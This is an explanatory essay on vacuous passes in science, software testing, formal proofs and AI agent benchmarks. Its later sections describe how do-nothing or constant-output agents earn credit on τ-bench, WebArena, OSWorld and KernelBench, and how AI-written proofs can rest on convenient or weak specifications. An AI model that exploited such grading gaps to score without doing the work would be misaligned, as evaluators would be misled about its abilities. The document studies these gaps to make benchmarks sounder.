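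Physicists at LIGO look for gravitational waves by measuring minute changes in the distance between mirrors kilometres apart. By 2010 they had found none. That September, a few authorised members secretly moved the mirrors to mimic a wave from two merging stars or black holes. Their colleagues knew that a fake signal might come at some point, but not when. They found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

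Because the fake signal entered at the mirrors, the exercise tested the instruments, the software and the people. Secrecy mattered for testing the people, since scientists who know that a signal is a test may look harder for it or argue less about whether to believe it. The exercise could not show that a real wave would move the mirrors or have the predicted shape, because the fake signal and the patterns the software searched for came from the same theory. Recovering one signal also reveals little about the search's sensitivity, so the team measures that by adding many simulated signals to the data by computer and counting how many the search recovers.

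The LZ experiment looks for dark matter with several tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota. A dark-matter particle that struck a xenon atom should produce a small flash of light and release some electrons. For the results it announced in 2024, the team mixed fake events of this kind, called salt, into the data. The analysts had to settle their rules for throwing out background events before they learned which events were fake, mainly to stop them from adjusting the rules, even unconsciously, to remove or keep particular events. Salt also works as a positive control on the analysis, because rules that threw out real dark-matter events would probably throw out the salt too.

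The LZ team adds salt (fake dark matter signals) to the data after the detector has recorded it, so the salt would still appear even if the xenon were contaminated or the light sensors had failed. To test the xenon and sensors, the team exposes the detector to radioactive sources whose particles strike xenon atoms much as dark matter would. LZ found no dark matter in 2024, and trusting that result requires both checks.

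Scientific journals can demand such controls in advance. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect the data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. The plan can include outcome-neutral criteria, which are conditions the data must meet for the experiment to count as a fair test. For example, a study of whether background music slows reading might require that participants read a difficult text more slowly than an easy one. If they don't, the journal can reject the paper because its measure of reading speed failed, but it can't reject the paper for finding that music had no effect.

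Setting the criteria beforehand stops a researcher from inventing a reason to distrust only the unwelcome results, but the criteria cover only what someone thought to include. For example, comparing the texts would not reveal that the headphones were unplugged.

### Bisphenol A: when the null is worth money

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in polycarbonate plastic and the resin that lines food cans. It mimics the hormone oestrogen, and small amounts leach into food and drink. Its manufacturers want these amounts to be harmless, so they hope animal studies will find no effect.

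vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A*, counted 115 animal studies of low doses published by the end of 2004, of which 94 reported significant effects. In 31 of them, effects appeared below 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, the dose that US regulators used as their safety reference. vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, gives the split by funding. Effects appeared in 94 of 104 government-funded studies (90%) and in none of the 11 that industry had paid for.

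Chance can't explain a gap like that. If the industry studies had each had the same 90% chance of finding an effect, the odds of eleven nulls in a row would be below one in a billion. But the counts alone don't show which side was wrong. Academic researchers find positive results easier to publish, so some of the 94 may be false alarms. Settling which side was wrong requires checking whether the industry studies could have detected a real effect.

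Vom Saal and Hughes argue that many of the null studies could not have detected an effect because they used a rat strain unsuitable for studying oestrogens. Vom Saal and Welshons (2005), in *Large effects from small exposures*, identify it as the CD-SD rat and describe it as insensitive even to potent oestrogen drugs. A large study by Tyl and colleagues used this strain, included no positive control, and found no low-dose effects. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program responded that researchers should choose animals based on whether they react to positive controls, "not on convenience and familiarity". According to vom Saal and Welshons, researchers in a few other studies gave some animals a known oestrogen, saw no difference from the untreated animals, and misrepresented this group in their reports. These positive controls had failed, which should have discredited the null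 results.

Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, answers the charge of insensitivity by saying that government researchers had detected the effects of two other oestrogenic substances in Sprague-Dawley rats at low doses. A committee of the German Society of Toxicology also rejects the charge, in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*. The committee thinks the most obvious explanation for the null results is that low doses of BPA do no harm. It adds that vom Saal's laboratory had early on found enlarged prostates in mice, but other laboratories, using more animals, could not reproduce the finding. By then vom Saal had closed the mouse colony, so nobody could tell whether those mice had been unusually sensitive or the result had been an artefact. Vom Saal and Welshons, however, cite an independent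 study that did replicate the finding in a different stock of mice.

The reply about the rats is a good answer to the claim that the strain cannot respond to oestrogen, but a weaker defence of the study that had no positive control. In E10's terms, it provides historical evidence of sensitivity but little evidence of how well that experiment was run.

Tyl's later study in mice did include a positive control, a group given the natural hormone estradiol at roughly 80 to 220 micrograms per kilogram per day. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers and colleagues (2009) object that this strain of mouse normally responds to far smaller doses. They estimate that BPA is about 1,000 times weaker than estradiol in the relevant pathway, so a test that needs 100 micrograms of estradiol to show an effect would need about 100 milligrams of BPA, which is 2,000 times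 the reference dose. If they are right, the positive control showed that the experiment could detect very large hormonal effects, but the dispute was about small ones.

A later government study, by the National Toxicology Program, had a better-matched control. It gave rats BPA at doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram, and gave other rats 0.05 or 0.5 micrograms of a synthetic oestrogen to check that the experiment could detect the effects of low doses. At the 1,000-to-1 conversion that Myers and colleagues use, the smaller oestrogen dose corresponds to 50 micrograms of BPA, the dose in dispute.

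Negative controls can fail as well. In one study by the US Food and Drug Administration, the rats meant to be free of BPA had about as much of it in their blood as the rats on the lowest dose. Scientific American's *New BPA Experiment Finds No Low-Dose Effects* reports that the scientists checked the cages, bedding and water without finding the source. They maintained that the contamination did not matter, because neither group showed any effects at low doses.

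This reply works only for some kinds of effect. If the harm from BPA grows steadily with the dose, rats on higher doses should still look worse than slightly contaminated controls. But vom Saal and others argue that some hormonal effects appear at very low doses and fade at higher ones. Such an effect could be present in both the control rats and the low-dose rats, and comparing them would show no difference. The contamination therefore matters most if the hypothesis being tested is true.

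*Strategic science translation in emerging science* quotes the trade association Bisphenol-A Europe, which points to the many regulators that found no concern for human health and suggests that studies that concluded the opposite often contain errors. Regulators have since come to disagree. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A 20,000-fold, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight.

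### Choosing an analysis that finds nothing

Even when the measurement works, a researcher can make an effect disappear in the analysis by adjusting a test until it is not significant. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "reverse P-hacking" for this. It is the opposite of the more familiar p-hacking, in which researchers try different ways of collecting or analysing data until a result becomes significant.

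When experimenters randomly assign animals to a treatment group and a control group, they often check that the groups did not differ beforehand, for example in body size. Nearly every researcher hopes for a null result here, because a difference would offer a rival explanation for any apparent treatment effect. But random assignment produces such differences by chance, so 5% of these checks should come out significant even when everyone has done everything right. Chuard and colleagues surveyed behavioural ecology papers and found that fewer than 5% of the checks were significant.

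Researchers may have adjusted the checks or left the embarrassing ones out of their papers, and readers can't tell which from the published record. Some may also have noticed an imbalance and reassigned the animals before starting, which would be sensible if they reported it. The finding is still useful because the correct number of significant results is known in advance, so readers can count how many are missing, which few other literatures of null results allow.

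Failed replications are a harder case. A scientist who repeats a famous experiment may have a reason to hope it fails, since overturning a well-known claim attracts attention, while the original team has an obvious reason to hope it succeeds. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* acknowledges that a failed replication may mean that the original finding was false, or that the replication was too small or badly carried out. To keep self-interest out of the results, the project hired independent laboratories, which exposed it to the objection that outsiders lack the original team's skills. Vom Saal made the same complaint about the laboratories that industry hired to repeat his BPA work, describing them in *The Toxic Origins of Disease* as staffed by people "who had no idea how to do the work". A positive control can test this objection directly, since a laboratory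 that detects a known effect of similar size has shown that it has the skill.

Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien argued in 2019 that replicators have enough freedom in design and analysis to publish misleading failures to replicate while appearing to follow strict standards. Their example was a dispute over a 2011 experiment by Bryan and others, in which asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" seemed to raise turnout by more than ten percentage points. A team led by the political scientist Alan Gerber had repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and found no difference between the wordings. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien reanalysed data from the dispute and concluded that choices about which elections to study and how to model the results had hidden a real effect. They added that preregistration (publishing the analysis plan beforehand) does not solve this,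 because a researcher can preregister a design that is unlikely to find the effect.

That last point holds whoever is right about voting, and outcome-neutral criteria are one way to address it. But the reanalysis has the same weakness as the analysis it criticises. The person who made the original claim co-wrote it, and its writers could see the data and had many defensible models to choose from. Gerber's group did not accept its conclusion, and later reported another experiment, designed to meet the objections, that again found no effect.

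Gerber's first replication also had something close to a positive control. Some people heard a short, ordinary appeal to vote, which appeared to raise turnout more than either of the disputed wordings. This suggests that the calls reached people and that a change in turnout could be detected in the records. It doesn't answer Bryan's objection that the wording matters only in elections people care about. The replication took place during low-profile primaries, where an ordinary appeal may work even if an appeal to identity does not.

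## How do software testers catch tests and proofs that cannot fail?

Adding a positive control to an experiment usually takes more patients, animals or phone calls, but programmers can break a program on purpose, rerun its tests and often see within minutes whether any fail. This has given them quick ways to find vacuous passes, where a test passes because the behaviour it should have checked never ran.

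### Requests that never arrive

Chip designers often use a program called a model checker, which tests whether a rule holds in every state that a model of the chip can reach. If the rule fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure. Otherwise, it reports only a pass.

A typical rule is "every request is eventually answered", which an engineer would write roughly like this:

always (request → eventually answer)

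The arrow means "if ... then", and an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. So if an engineer connects the wrong wire and no request ever occurs in the model, the rule holds, even if the part of the chip that answers requests is missing.

In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, who worked for IBM in Haifa, published an automatic check for this, and they extended the work in 2001. After a pass, the model checker replaces the "then" part with something that is never true and runs again:

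always (request → false)

This new rule can hold only if no request ever occurs, so if it holds, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the checker prints a sequence that contains a request. The chip passed the original rule, so this request gets an answer, and the engineer can follow the sequence to see whether the chip handles it sensibly.

Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of rules typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the chip's surroundings. The 20% figure is from one group's experience, not a controlled count, but it would put b, the chance of a broken procedure in the earlier formula, at about 0.2 for a first run.

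Later researchers also replaced other parts of the rule, which produced warnings that engineers did not care about. For example, replacing "request" with "true" gives a rule that answers keep coming whether or not anyone asks. A chip that sends an answer every tenth cycle would pass both this rule and the original. The original rule then holds regardless of requests, but the designer may have intended that. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not treat every vacuous pass as a problem, and propose looking for a narrower kind, in which the triggering condition never occurs.

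In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman rank the warnings by how likely the changed rule would be to hold if each signal were on or off at random. If a coin toss decided at each step whether there was a request, the chance of seeing none in 20 steps would be about one in a million, and it would shrink towards zero as the run continued. Answers decided the same way would almost certainly keep coming. A chip that never receives a request is therefore much more suspicious than one that keeps sending answers.

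Beer and colleagues' check catches only rules that nothing triggers. If a chip serves two devices and the model leaves out requests from one of them, the other device's requests still trigger a rule covering both. To find the gap, an engineer would need a separate rule for each device.

### Tests that pass without checking anything

Most software has no formal model, and programmers rely on unit tests. A unit test runs a small part of a program and compares the result with the expected one, in lines called assertions. The test fails if an assertion is false, so a test in which no assertion runs will pass.

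*Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) names these tests after the green light that testing tools show for a pass. It gives an example from Pharo, an open-source programming language. One test was meant to check that a function writes out a list with commas between the items. The test creates an empty text called `result`, runs the function, splits `result` at the commas and compares each piece with the original list. But the programmer had misunderstood where the function's output would go, so `result` stays empty, there are no pieces to compare, and the test passes whatever the function writes. Someone reported the problem in February 2013, but the report was easy to overlook because the test was green. The developers closed the report without doing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

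The team built a tool called DrTest to find such tests automatically. It first checks each test's code for assertions, either in the test itself or in a helper function. It then runs the tests with modified assertion functions that record that they ran before doing their usual job. A test is rotten if it passes and contains assertions but ran none of them. DrTest puts tests with no assertions in a separate category, because programmers sometimes write a test just to see whether the code crashes.

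In eight parts of Pharo, DrTest flagged 34 of about 14,500 tests. Fifteen were in the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Ten of these were supposed to be skipped if the source code was unavailable, but the condition was reversed, so they were skipped whenever it was available. The other five were meant to check a feature that rewrites code while it runs, but a bug in that feature inserted an early exit into the tests themselves, so they ended before reaching their assertions.

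The group's larger study, the 2019 paper *Rotten Green Tests*, found 294 rotten tests among 19,905, or about 1.5%. That is far below the 20% that Beer and colleagues saw, perhaps partly because these were mature projects and not first runs. Some flagged tests are fine, such as one with an assertion that always fails, placed after a line that should raise an error. If the code works, the error comes first and the assertion never runs.

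The 2018 version of DrTest missed tests in which one assertion ran and the others didn't. The 2019 paper describes a version that checks each place where a test calls an assertion, and reports that it misses no rotten tests. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, searched 67 popular Java projects for assertions that never ran, and found 427 affected tests in 26 of them. One test, in Alibaba's Sentinel library, checked every item in a list that was always empty. In 253 of the tests, the assertion was in a branch that did not run, which can be harmless. For example, a test might check one thing on new versions of Java and another on old ones, so each run skips one of the two checks.

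Python projects have rotten tests too, and in both Python and Pharo some hid real bugs. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes a detector built into a popular C++ testing framework. The detector found 183 assertions that never ran in the tests of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, and one in the framework's own tests. A post on the LLVM forum, *Rotten Green Tests project*, mentions a noticeable number of false positives, some from tests that programmers had deliberately switched off.

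A developer asked whether existing tools could already have shown which lines of the tests never ran. In *Rotten Green Tests project*, paulr (2021) replied that they could, but that it was "quite clear no-one *has* done that". Nobody had a reason to look because the tests were passing.

The testing company Antithesis provides an `ALWAYS` assertion that fails if its condition is ever false or if the program never reaches that line. A programmer who wants an unreached assertion to pass, as it usually would, has to write `ALWAYS_OR_UNREACHABLE`. This makes it harder to write a vacuous check by accident, although a programmer can still write a condition that is always true.

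### Breaking the program on purpose

An assertion can run and still check very little. Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, measures how much a program's tests can detect. A tool makes a small change to the program, runs the tests, and records whether any fail. It then restores the program and tries another change.

Take a function that charges 10 for a ticket and half that for children under 12:

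```
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 10
    if age < 12:
        price = price / 2
    return price
```

Suppose a tester calls the function with the ages 8 and 30. Together, the two calls run all five lines, so the line coverage, the share of lines that ran during testing, is 100% even if the tester forgot to check the prices. The table shows what happens with six small changes under three sets of tests. The first set checks nothing, the second checks that the prices are 5 and 10, and the third also checks that a 12-year-old pays 10.

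| Change | No checks | Ages 8 and 30 | Ages 8, 12 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price = 10` becomes `price = 11` | missed | caught | caught |
| `age < 12` becomes `age > 12` | missed | caught | caught |
| `age < 12` becomes `age <= 12` | missed | missed | caught |
| `age < 12` becomes `age < 13` | missed | missed | caught |
| `price / 2` becomes `price * 2` | missed | caught | caught |
| `return price` becomes `return 0` | missed | caught | caught |
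| **Changes caught** | **0 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

Line coverage is 100% in all three cases because it measures which lines ran, not whether a test compared the result with the right answer. A rotten test can also make coverage misleading. Delplanque and colleagues point out that the test for the comma-separated list made the function appear covered, whereas a coverage report without that test might have shown that nobody had tested it.

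Mutation testing can be slow because the tool has to run the tests again for every change. With 1,000 changes and a ten-minute set of tests, this would take about a week on one machine. Some changes also make no difference to what the program does. If the full ticket price is always 10, for example, replacing `price / 2` with `price - 5` gives the same result, and no test could catch it. Somebody has to identify these changes, or the tests will look worse than they are.

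A version that needs less computation deletes the whole body of a function and checks whether any test fails. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez and colleagues (2018) applied this to more than 28,000 Java methods (functions). Every project they examined had methods that the tests ran but whose removal no test detected. They also concluded that developers would not think most of these methods worth the effort of better tests. An undetected deletion is therefore a reason to look at the code, but it doesn't always call for another test.

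The mutation tool can break as well. If it changes a copy of the program that the tests do not use, it will report that the tests caught nothing, and a tester will probably investigate. A fault that stops every changed program from starting is more dangerous, because a poorly written tool might then count every change as caught. As a negative control, testers can run the tests on an unchanged program prepared in the same way. Those tests should pass, so a failure exposes the fault.

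### Planting bugs to estimate how many remain

Error seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s, also puts faults into a program but uses them to estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose a team plants 20 bugs and gives the program to testers who don't know where they are. The testers find 15 of the planted bugs and 30 real ones. If real and planted bugs are equally easy to find, which is often doubtful, the testers have found about three-quarters of each:

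real bugs in total ≈ 30 × 20 / 15 = 40

About 10 real bugs therefore remain, but this estimate is rough because so few bugs were planted. Finding 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would put the total number of real bugs between about 33 and 59. Luck in finding the real bugs adds further uncertainty.

If the testers find 15 planted bugs and no real ones, the formula estimates that there are no real bugs, which is too confident. The planted bugs still show that the testing works, with a sensitivity of about 75%. If the program had a 30% chance of containing a bug beforehand, finding no real bugs lowers that chance to 9.7%. If the testers found none of the planted bugs either, the formula would divide by zero, and the team would know that something was wrong with the testing.

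Testers can also plant errors in the answers they compare. In *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors*, Frost (2026) tested three public implementations of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST publishes test inputs with the correct outputs. Frost ran 1,650 comparisons over three repetitions and all of them matched, but a comparison program that always printed "match" would have given the same result.

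Frost therefore added three controls and wrote down beforehand what each should produce: one mismatch in the output data, one wrong verdict on whether a key was valid, and one error from a garbled reply. All three produced the expected result. This shows that the comparison could fail in each of these ways, but not that NIST's test inputs would expose a subtle bug in an implementation. To measure that, someone would have to put bugs into the implementations.

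The protocol also keeps failures from being counted as correct answers. In some ML-KEM tests, the software must decide whether a key is valid. If the testing program treated any crash as a rejection, software that crashed on every key would pass every test that uses an invalid key. Frost counts a rejection only when the software gives a documented signal for an invalid key, and records a crash as an error.

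Leaving out tests can mislead in a similar way. The implementation in the programming language Go could run only 70 of the 240 test cases, and Frost lists the other 170 as unsupported. If Frost had left those out, a reader would have seen a perfect score for Go and might have assumed that it covered everything the other implementations did.

### Fuzzing the wrong part of a library

Fuzzing programs can run for years without executing the code that contains a bug. Green, Brown and Le Goues (2026), in *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching*, found a case in pupnp, a library that helps devices on a home network find each other and is used by the VLC media player. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects and has found more than 50,000 bugs, had been running a fuzzing program for three years on pupnp's code for XML, a text format in which elements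 can carry named attributes. That program never called the functions for adding attributes, so it could not have found a bug in them.

One bug took six function calls to trigger. A program had to create a document and an element, create and attach an attribute, then create and attach a second attribute with the same name. The second attribute also needed a namespace, a label that distinguishes identical names from different sources. Attaching this second attribute crashed the library. The maintainers fixed this and several related bugs within a day of the report.

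A coverage report could have revealed that the attribute functions never ran, although it cannot show whether a test checks anything. Such a report would have been less useful for PromeFuzz, an automatic tool the team tried on the same code. PromeFuzz wrote 31 fuzzing programs, and each of the six functions appeared in at least one of them, but no program called all six. The XML code has 81 functions, so a random sequence of six calls has a one in 282 billion chance of being the right one.

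The team's own system, STITCH, uses a language model to write a small block of code for each function. While it runs, the fuzzer joins these blocks in different orders and keeps the combinations that reach new code. Each block can record facts about the objects it handles, such as whether a file is open, and stops the sequence if the next call would break the library's rules. In a comparison on 33 benchmarks, STITCH found 30 real bugs, while four other tools together found 10. When the team ran it on 1,365 widely used open-source projects, it found 131 new bugs in 102 of them. Developers have fixed 73 of the bugs.

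That leaves 1,263 projects where STITCH reported nothing new. Some may have no bugs of the kind it looks for. But the rules that prevent false alarms could also hide bugs. If the language model wrote a rule that was too strict, sequences would stop without an error before reaching the buggy code. The fuzzer would report no crashes, just as it would for a library with no such bugs. Planting a known bug deep in a few of these libraries would show how often this happens.

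Even a fuzzing program that reaches the right code can miss a bug that causes no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the unwritten rules for how software should behave. For example, a file server might send one customer another customer's documents without crashing, and a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would report nothing. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

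### True theorems about the wrong thing

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would think to try. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq reject a proof with a false step, but they accept a correct proof of a useless statement.

A proof cannot fail if its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a function never reads past the end of a list. The proof assumes that the requested position is inside the list and, because of a mistake elsewhere, that the list is empty. No input satisfies both assumptions, so the programmer can prove anything from them, including both that the function never crashes and that it always crashes.

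A simple check is to ask for one example that satisfies all the assumptions. Another is to try to prove something false from them, much as Beer and colleagues did when they replaced "eventually answer" with "false". If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. If an AI system tries and fails, that is weaker evidence that the assumptions are consistent, since the system may have missed a proof.

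A statement can also be weaker than the programmer intended. For example, a programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting function's output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with computer-checked proofs, warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". They proved that the kernel's compiled code follows its specification, and that the specification has security properties, such as preventing anyone from changing data without permission. The second step can expose a specification too weak to guarantee those properties.

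AI has made this problem more pressing because proofs are now much easier to write. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and the proofs run to 180 million lines.

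OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted existing fuzzing programs into formal statements, and Claude then had to prove that these programs could not crash. Because Claude did not write the statements from scratch, it was harder for it to choose a convenient one. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat that let a program write past the end of a buffer. These bugs are good evidence that the proof attempts dealt with real code.

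But any gaps in the fuzzing programs carry over to the statements. If a fuzzing program never calls the attribute functions in pupnp, a bug in those functions cannot crash it, so a correct proof about the program would leave the bug in place. This is a realistic worry because Sheng and colleagues found faulty fuzzing programs in their audit. A fuzzing program that causes false crashes would make the proof fail, and someone would probably investigate, but one that skips the difficult functions would make the proof easier. Testers could check for skipped functions by planting a bug in each important function and seeing whether the proof still succeeds.

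The proofs are also limited to inputs under 64 MB and to a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, but a decompression library that always returned an empty file could meet that standard. OpenNET reports that for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, Claude also proved that the code follows the format's published specification, which rules out always returning an empty file.

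Some statements are much easier than others for a person to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The final theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, fits on one line. A mathematician can read that line and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no extra assumptions. If one of the intermediate theorems were vacuous, the checked proof of the final theorem would still be valid. Software rarely has such a short and familiar statement of what it should do.

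When an AI system writes both the proof and the description of the program, the description needs checking as well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated an Anthropic toolkit's code into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such an exercise does not show whether the code is correct, because the proofs cover only the AI's model of it. If a faulty model leads to a bug report, a programmer can catch the mistake by trying to reproduce the bug in the real code, but a proof that there are no bugs gives the programmer nothing to reproduce.

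Tolmach and Klaus point out that programmers can also run these models as a reference for fuzzing. A tester can give the model and the real program the same inputs and look for differences, which would expose many mistakes in the model. If no differences appear, the tester still has to make sure the comparison works, for example by changing one line of the program and checking that the outputs no longer match.

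## How often do agent benchmarks give credit for doing nothing?

People who build benchmarks for AI agents can check their grading by running an agent that takes no action or returns an empty reply, just as programmers can check their tests by breaking the program. This do-nothing agent should score close to zero, but on one widely used benchmark it scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark came out.

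### An airline agent that never replies

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested how well agents handle customer service for two invented businesses, an airline and an online shop. The airline part has 50 tasks. In each, a language model plays a customer, following written instructions about what to ask for. The agent reads the airline's rules, talks to the customer and uses software tools to look up or change bookings in a database.

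The rules forbid some requests, such as changing a basic economy ticket or canceling it more than 24 hours after booking. When a customer asks for something forbidden, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged.

At the end of the conversation, the grader compares the database with the one that a correct agent would have left. For some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as an amount of money. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

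score = (database matches) × (required text is present)

In many refusal tasks, the correct final database is identical to the starting one and the agent's reply doesn't have to include any specific text, so an agent that does nothing passes both the database check and the text check.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. The GPT-4o agent had scored about 35% and 61%. The three-point difference on the airline tasks amounts to one or two tasks, which could easily be luck. The more serious problem is that an agent could score up to 38% on them without completing any task that required an action, so the 35% alone doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent ever completed one.

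Yao and colleagues had warned that a full score might not be enough to show success. For example, an agent could return an item without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but still leaves the database in the correct state.

They also introduced pass^k, a measure of reliability that gives the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any k. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success in each attempt at every task would score 80% for one attempt but only 0.8⁵, or 33%, for five. It would then rank below the do-nothing agent, even though pass^k is meant to favour dependable agents.

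Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard, lists 13 agents with scores from 21.3% to 58.8%. If an empty reply passes 19 of the 50 tasks, it scores 38%, which is higher than four of those agents. Even the top score is hard to interpret, because it corresponds to an average of 29.4 passed tasks without showing which ones. The best agent may have passed all 19 of the tasks that an empty reply passes and solved only a third of the other 31. It may also have failed all 19 and solved 95% of the others, which is far-fetched but consistent with the total.

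The leaderboard also carries a warning about known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. In some of the faulty tasks, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the rules forbid cancelling, so an agent that correctly refused would fail.

### What changed in later versions

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since patched the tasks. The current version came out in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the developers. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes stricter scoring criteria and corrections to the airline and retail tasks, many of which came from outside audits. The documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, reports more than 75 corrections. But Sierra's announcement does not mention do-nothing agents, so it doesn't show whether an empty reply can still pass.

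Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, which implements the successor benchmark in the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, adds another check. Its airline tasks have goals written in ordinary language, and a second language model judges whether the agent met them. Whether this catches an empty reply depends on how the goals are worded. A silent agent fails "explain that the ticket is not refundable" but meets "do not issue a refund". The implementation also requires the agent to make all the expected tool calls correctly, but a silent agent meets this requirement if a refusal task has no expected calls. The documentation lists no ordinary-language goals for the retail tasks.

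WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes some questions that have no answer, where the correct response is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that its grading model also accepted an empty reply to these questions, which let an agent that did nothing pass 4.4% of all tasks.

### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

The τ-bench result comes from a broader project by Zhu and colleagues. They surveyed 17 benchmarks, most of them used by large AI companies, and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets out what a sound benchmark should do. They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks.

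The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task should measure. Outcome validity means that the grader gives credit if and only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

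Zhu and colleagues describe a pass for doing nothing in only two of their ten detailed assessments, those of τ-bench and WebArena. Seven of the ten benchmarks have flaws in task validity, but that count covers more than rewarded inaction, because a benchmark counts as flawed if it misses a single item. MLE-bench, which sets agents machine-learning competitions, is among the seven because its instructions don't state the versions of important software, such as Python. τ-bench is not among them. Zhu and colleagues introduce the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, but their detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and records the problem under outcome validity.

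None of the ten benchmarks had published a score for a do-nothing agent. GAIA, a test of general assistants, came closest by reporting how well a search engine did. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues give an example of good reporting for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries. The example includes a do-nothing score of 0%, as expected when an agent has to write a query that returns the right rows.

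A score of 0% for an empty reply does not rule out every kind of free credit. KernelBench asks agents to write fast code for graphics chips, then feeds random numbers to that code and to a correct version and compares the results. One function subtracts 2 from each number and replaces any negative result with 0:

f(x) = max(0, x − 2)

One function always returns 0 when its random test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so code that ignores its input and returns zeros would pass. Another function rescales n numbers so that they add up to 1 and then takes their average, which is always 1/n. Zhu and colleagues flag both functions as insensitive to the test inputs. An agent that handed in an empty file would fail these tasks, so to catch the problem testers would also need a trivial agent that returns constants.

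### Impossible tasks in other benchmarks

OSWorld tests whether models can operate an ordinary computer, for example by editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that about 8% of its 361 tasks are impossible by design, typically because the application cannot do what the task requires. The agent is supposed to say that these tasks are infeasible.

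Requiring an agent to state that a task is impossible is better than accepting silence, but an agent that said this about every task would still score about 8%. An agent that could not read the screen might do so in good faith. When the best models scored under 10% on OSWorld, such an agent would have nearly matched them, if the share of impossible tasks was similar then. This mattered much less by the time of Epoch AI's review, when the best models had reached almost 70%.

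Other OSWorld tasks become impossible by accident. About 10% rely on live information from the internet. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. An agent that correctly reported one of these as infeasible would presumably get no credit, because the grader still checks for a result.

The table compares the credit available for responses that require no work.

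| Benchmark | Response | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline (original) | Empty reply | 38% |
| τ-bench, retail (original) | Empty reply | 6% |
| WebArena | Empty reply | 4.4% |
| OSWorld | "This task is infeasible" every time | About 8% |
| BIRD | Empty reply | 0% |

The airline figure is an outlier in this small group. It comes from a benchmark of only 50 tasks, in a domain where much of the agent's job is refusing requests.

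### A file that the agent must not read

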